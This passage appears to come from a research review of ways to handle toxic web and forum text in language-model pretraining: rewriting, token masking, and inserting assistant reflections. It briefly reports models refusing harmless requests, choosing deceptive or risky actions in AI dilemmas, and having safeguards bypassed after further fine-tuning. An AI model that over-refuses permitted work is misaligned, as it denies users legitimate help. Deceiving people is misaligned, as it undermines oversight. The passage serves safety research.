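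Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, try to stay closer to the original. They have a language model rewrite a toxic text while a smaller model, trained on toxic text, runs alongside it. Wherever the smaller model rates a word as much more likely than the rewriting model does, they lower that word's score. They generate several versions and choose the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity in meaning to the original.

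They applied this to DynaHate, the collection of statements that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, and fine-tuned existing models on the rewritten statements. GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the best competing methods. When they rewrote the text using instructions without the toxic model, the probability fell only to 0.48, so the benefit depends on how the text is rewritten.

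The fine-tuned model's text was also less varied and, by an automatic measure, less fluent. Its proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues warn that rewriting can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional force, and note that it removes non-standard spellings.

This is a serious drawback for dialects. A rewritten AAL post may keep its information, but if the program turns it into mainstream English, the model learns no more about the dialect than if a filter had deleted the post. Polite rewriting can also leave a racist argument intact while making toxicity filters and readers less likely to notice it. Maini and colleagues avoid this by adding an explanation of what is wrong with the content, but the result no longer represents what the poster thought.

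Rewriting is also expensive, since a language model has to generate billions of tokens. Neither study tested it on imageboard threads, which would probably be harder to rewrite than ordinary web pages because the model has to interpret irony and slang correctly to preserve a post's meaning.

### Hiding or masking single words

A filter can also act on individual tokens. Rathi and Radford's medical filter replaced flagged tokens with a placeholder. They also tested loss masking, which leaves the flagged tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them.

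With masking, the loss for a document is

loss = −Σ (1 − m_i) log p(x_i | earlier tokens),

where x_i is the token at position i, p is the probability the model gave it, and m_i is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other. Suppose the model gives "moron" a probability of 0.01 in the invented post. Ordinary training adds −ln 0.01, or 4.6, to the loss and pushes the model to make the word more likely. Masking adds nothing. The word remains visible when the model predicts the next sentence, so the model can still learn what usually follows an insult.

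Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest, hiding medical tokens made the model predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole medical documents was equivalent to dividing the computing power by about 30. When the researchers set both methods to do equal damage to medical knowledge, hiding tokens did less damage to the neighbouring subject of biology. Hiding tokens barely affected scores in less closely related subjects.

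A large model doesn't have to label all the text. The researchers used a large model's internal features to label a small sample, then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to label the rest. But abuse is harder to label this way than medical vocabulary, because a sarcastic post may contain no single word, like "moron", that a program could easily hide.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* tested masking more directly on forum text, using the Reddit documents in its swapping experiment. A classifier scored each sentence, and the researchers masked every sentence that was even possibly toxic, a total of 115 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens.

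The masked model recognised toxic comments better than one trained normally on the same documents, and its own writing didn't become more toxic. Both results held after light instruction training. The masked model also predicted harmless Reddit posts slightly better, with a perplexity of 17.1, compared with 17.4 after normal training and 18.8 for the original model without the Reddit text. So it had learned the site's informal style without learning to imitate half the text. Penalising the model for predicting toxic words, an alternative to masking, raised this perplexity to 17.9, probably because it also discourages harmless writing in the same style.

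This is the best evidence for any of these methods on forum text, but the model was small, the Reddit text came late in training, and Reddit is more closely moderated than /pol/. Nobody has published the same test with 4chan threads or for a whole pretraining run.

Masking would also be better for dialects than deletion. If the classifier wrongly flags a post in AAL, the post stays in the model's context, so the model can still learn to understand AAL but gets less training in writing it. That may suit the users who, as Deas and colleagues noted, prefer answers in mainstream English, but it would be a loss for someone who wants help writing dialogue in AAL. The placeholder method loses more, because it also removes the words from the context.

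### Adding a commentator with better values

The last method keeps the text of harmful pages and adds an example of how an assistant should respond to it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of values and had a language model apply it to pages from Dolma 3. For each chosen page, the model wrote a first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, on the text up to a random point. A program inserted the reflection at that point, after a marker that indicates the assistant is speaking.

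The researchers did this for every page their classifier rated as harmful and for a random selection of harmless pages with the same total number of tokens. Together, these pages made up about 10% of the documents, but the reflections added only 0.55% to the training text. During post-training, the model learned to answer users in the same voice, after the same marker.

This fits the persona theory of Marks and colleagues. The model still learns how some posters talk from a thread full of insults, and it learns from the reflection that the assistant is a different speaker with different values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, too, adding examples of good behaviour did more than removing bad ones.

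The main experiment compared models with three billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained normally, another learned nothing from the harmful pages, and the others trained on reflections throughout pretraining, near its end, or both. The models trained on reflections from the start most often chose answers that followed the listed values. They also chose risky or deceptive actions less often in moral dilemmas about AI systems, even though the reflections had not targeted those dilemmas. Reflections added only near the end did not help on the dilemmas, but they were enough to make the model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards.

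In the dilemmas, the advantage over ordinary training was about 2 percentage points for a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, and 18 points for the larger one. This is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Minder and colleagues also measured which of the offered options the models assigned a higher probability, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

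The benefits depend on later training. The advantage on the dilemmas did not appear when post-training used ordinary assistant answers instead of answers in the matching voice. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of every model and raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Models with early reflections still had better values than the others, but were not clearly better at refusing those requests. Mixing in 5% of the original safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

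In smaller experiments, putting summaries or third-person comments in the same places as the reflections had little effect on how well the model followed the listed values. Commenting only on harmful pages, or only on harmless ones, worked less well than commenting on both. The versions with reflections refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 33.2% for the model that Maini and colleagues had trained on rewritten pages, so the gains did not come from refusing everything.

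The method preserves all the original wording, including any dialect, and misclassifying a page has only a mild effect because harmless pages get reflections too. A badly written reflection could still do harm, for example by treating ordinary AAL as disrespectful. The method also takes less compute than rewriting. The reflections totaled 2.7 billion tokens, while the rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining* totaled over 100 billion, although a model still had to read 51 million documents to write the reflections.

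Minder and colleagues did not examine forum threads separately, and none of their main tests measures rudeness. A direct test could pretrain two models on the Harvard researchers' mix of C4 and 4chan posts, one with reflections inserted into the 4chan posts and one without, and compare how the finished assistants answer an insult.
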